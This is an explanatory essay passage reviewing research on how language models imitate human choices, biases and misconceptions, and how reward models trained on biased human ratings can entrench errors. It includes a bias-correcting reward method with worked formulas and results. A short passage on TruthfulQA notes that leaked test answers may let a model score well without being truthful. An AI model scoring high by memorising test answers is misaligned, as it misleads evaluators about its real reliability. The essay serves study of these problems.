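Unlike a record of choices, human text also includes criticism of mistaken choices. A model trained to imitate text learns both the mistakes and the criticism. When asked for a decision, it might repeat a mistake or follow the criticism, depending on which is more common in similar text.

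Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how two post-trained models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, respond to descriptions of human behaviour. In one study, they told the models about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, along with several similar examples. Anyone who wants more money would make these choices, so they reveal no preference for Tenits. But the models became more willing to accept a sure payment when it was in the currency people had chosen. GPT-4o's explanations showed that it had inferred a human preference for that currency every time.

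In another study, the models read the abstract of a research paper on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They then decided whether to accept a series of bets on a coin toss. One abstract reported that people give losses 1.96 times as much weight as gains, and another reported 1.07 times. GPT-4o's decisions implied a weight of 1.79 after it read the first abstract and 1.04 after it read the second, compared with 1.09 when it read nothing. Qwen's weights were 1.17 and 1.05. GPT-4o became more loss-averse after reading the first abstract even though that abstract described loss aversion as a bias.

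The prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so the models may have been following it when they acted like the people in the paper. The study also tested the effect of text in the prompt, which may differ from the effect of the same text in training data.

### Similar choices for different reasons

Even when a language model makes the same choices as people, it may not weigh the options as they do. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 post-trained models on a dataset of 140,000 questions, in which they chose between a standard and a premium version of products such as jam. Some questions presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine errand. According to a recent economic theory, people who see a purchase as a treat pay more attention to quality and less to price.

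Every model chose the premium product more often when the purchase was a treat, and the average model did so more than twice as often. Sun and colleagues then varied the prices and qualities slightly to estimate how much weight ten of the models gave to each under five ways of describing the purchase. The model gave more weight to quality and less to price, as the theory predicts for people, in only 26% of the combinations. Both weights moved the wrong way in 12%, and only one moved as predicted in the rest. Larger models and models that reasoned step by step were not reliably closer to the theory.

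Sun and colleagues took the human pattern from the theory and earlier experiments rather than asking people the same questions. If the pattern is right, these models could match people's choices at today's prices and still respond differently than people do when prices change. A reward function inferred from the models' choices would then be a poor guide to what people want.

Models can also exaggerate human biases. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) gave 1,648 people six classic decision problems through a chatbot, then asked language models to respond as each participant would. One problem tested whether people favour a job offer more when it is described as the existing arrangement. The effect on people was about as large as a change from 39% to 61% choosing that option, compared with a change from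 1% to 99% for GPT-4.1.

A model that gives every simulated person the most popular answer will exaggerate in this way, just as low-temperature sampling turned a frequent mistake into a constant one in situation 2. GPT-4.1 still correctly predicted whether a bias would appear in 9 of the 12 cases. The newer GPT-5 was right in only 4 or 5, depending on the prompt's wording, unless the prompt told it to be biased.

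*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that language models generally amplify human biases, and more so with each generation. But Binz and colleagues cite earlier research in which human-like biases disappeared from newer models. Either trend would make post-trained models worse at predicting people, so the growing gap in the Qwen family is consistent with both.

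### Imitated falsehoods

Before most of this research existed, people already worried that language models would copy human errors. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. If most people who write about knuckle-cracking say it causes arthritis, a good imitator will usually say so too. A larger model trained on the same text might only become better at repeating the myth.

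*CHORD* (2026), which develops a method for detecting false statements by language models, still uses the test's lists of correct and incorrect answers to check whether a model has repeated a misconception. But the questions have been public for years, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence that they have leaked into training data. A high score could therefore mean that a model has learned to give true answers over popular but false ones, or that it was trained on the test's answers. In the second case, it would still be imitating text and might repeat other myths that no test covers.

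### Learning from biased raters

Developers often use human ratings to correct what a model has learned from text, but raters have biases too. In a well-known problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If raters prefer that answer, a reward model fitted by maximum likelihood with the Bradley–Terry formula will give it the higher score.

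Assuming raters are less rational doesn't solve the problem if the assumption applies equally to every rating. Choices like those in situation 2 give B a fitted reward 0.85T higher than A's, so no temperature T puts A ahead.

Horter and colleagues instead set the rationality parameter, b = 1/T, separately for each comparison. They ask a language model, acting as a judge, for the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a bias, and then calculate

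$$b=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-k(\theta-D)\big)}$$

The threshold θ determines how high a choice's probability of bias must be before the choice loses influence, and k determines how sharply the influence falls. Suppose θ is 0.5 and k is 10, and the judge gives choices of B an 80% probability of bias and choices of A a 20% probability. Then b is about 0.05 for choices of B and 0.95 for A.

To see which option gets the higher reward, start with a gap of zero. Each choice of A pushes the gap up in proportion to its b, and each choice of B pushes it down in proportion to its own. A therefore comes out ahead if

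$$0.3\,b_A>0.7\,b_B$$

which easily holds here. It fails if the judge can barely tell the choices apart. With probabilities of 55% and 45%, b would be 0.38 for B and 0.62 for A, and B would still get the higher reward.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger 29 biases. For each question, they paired a correct answer with a biased one and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer in a fixed share of comparisons. They fitted a reward model and used it to train a language model. Before this training, the language model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly.

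| Biased ratings for each correct one | Correct answers, fixed rationality | Correct answers, rationality set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When three-quarters of the ratings were biased and the rest were correct, the model trained in the standard way was right less than 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whichever answer has the higher reward, so if most raters make the same error, the model can learn to make it almost every time.

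The new method worked only where the judge could identify the bias. It raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points over standard training for the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four that it identified with less than 55% accuracy. Horter and colleagues also gave the judge some human help by checking it against 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversing its verdicts on biases that it consistently got backwards. Pan and colleagues similarly used a handful of expert labels to tell good decisions from bad ones.

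The judge presumably learned about biases from human text, where psychologists have described them at length, so it can't be expected to recognise a bias that nobody has written about.

The raters in this experiment were simulated, and the questions had known answers. With real raters, it is often unclear whether an unusual choice is a mistake. Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences which their biases hide, an assumption that Infante and colleagues dispute. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer could be paternalistic. They respond that they do this only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally.

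### What superhuman models learned from

The strongest language models now outperform people at many tasks, including some in mathematics and programming. Their developers first trained them to imitate human text, then used reinforcement learning, often on problems where a program can check the answer. Their success is therefore not evidence that imitation alone can surpass people. Similarly, the chess engine Leela needed the results of its games to become superhuman.

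Imitation still affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. The formula for post-training multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. If the base model gives the correct answer once in a thousand attempts, that answer becomes the most likely once its reward exceeds that of every alternative by about 6.9β. An answer to which the base model assigns zero probability stays at zero however large its reward.
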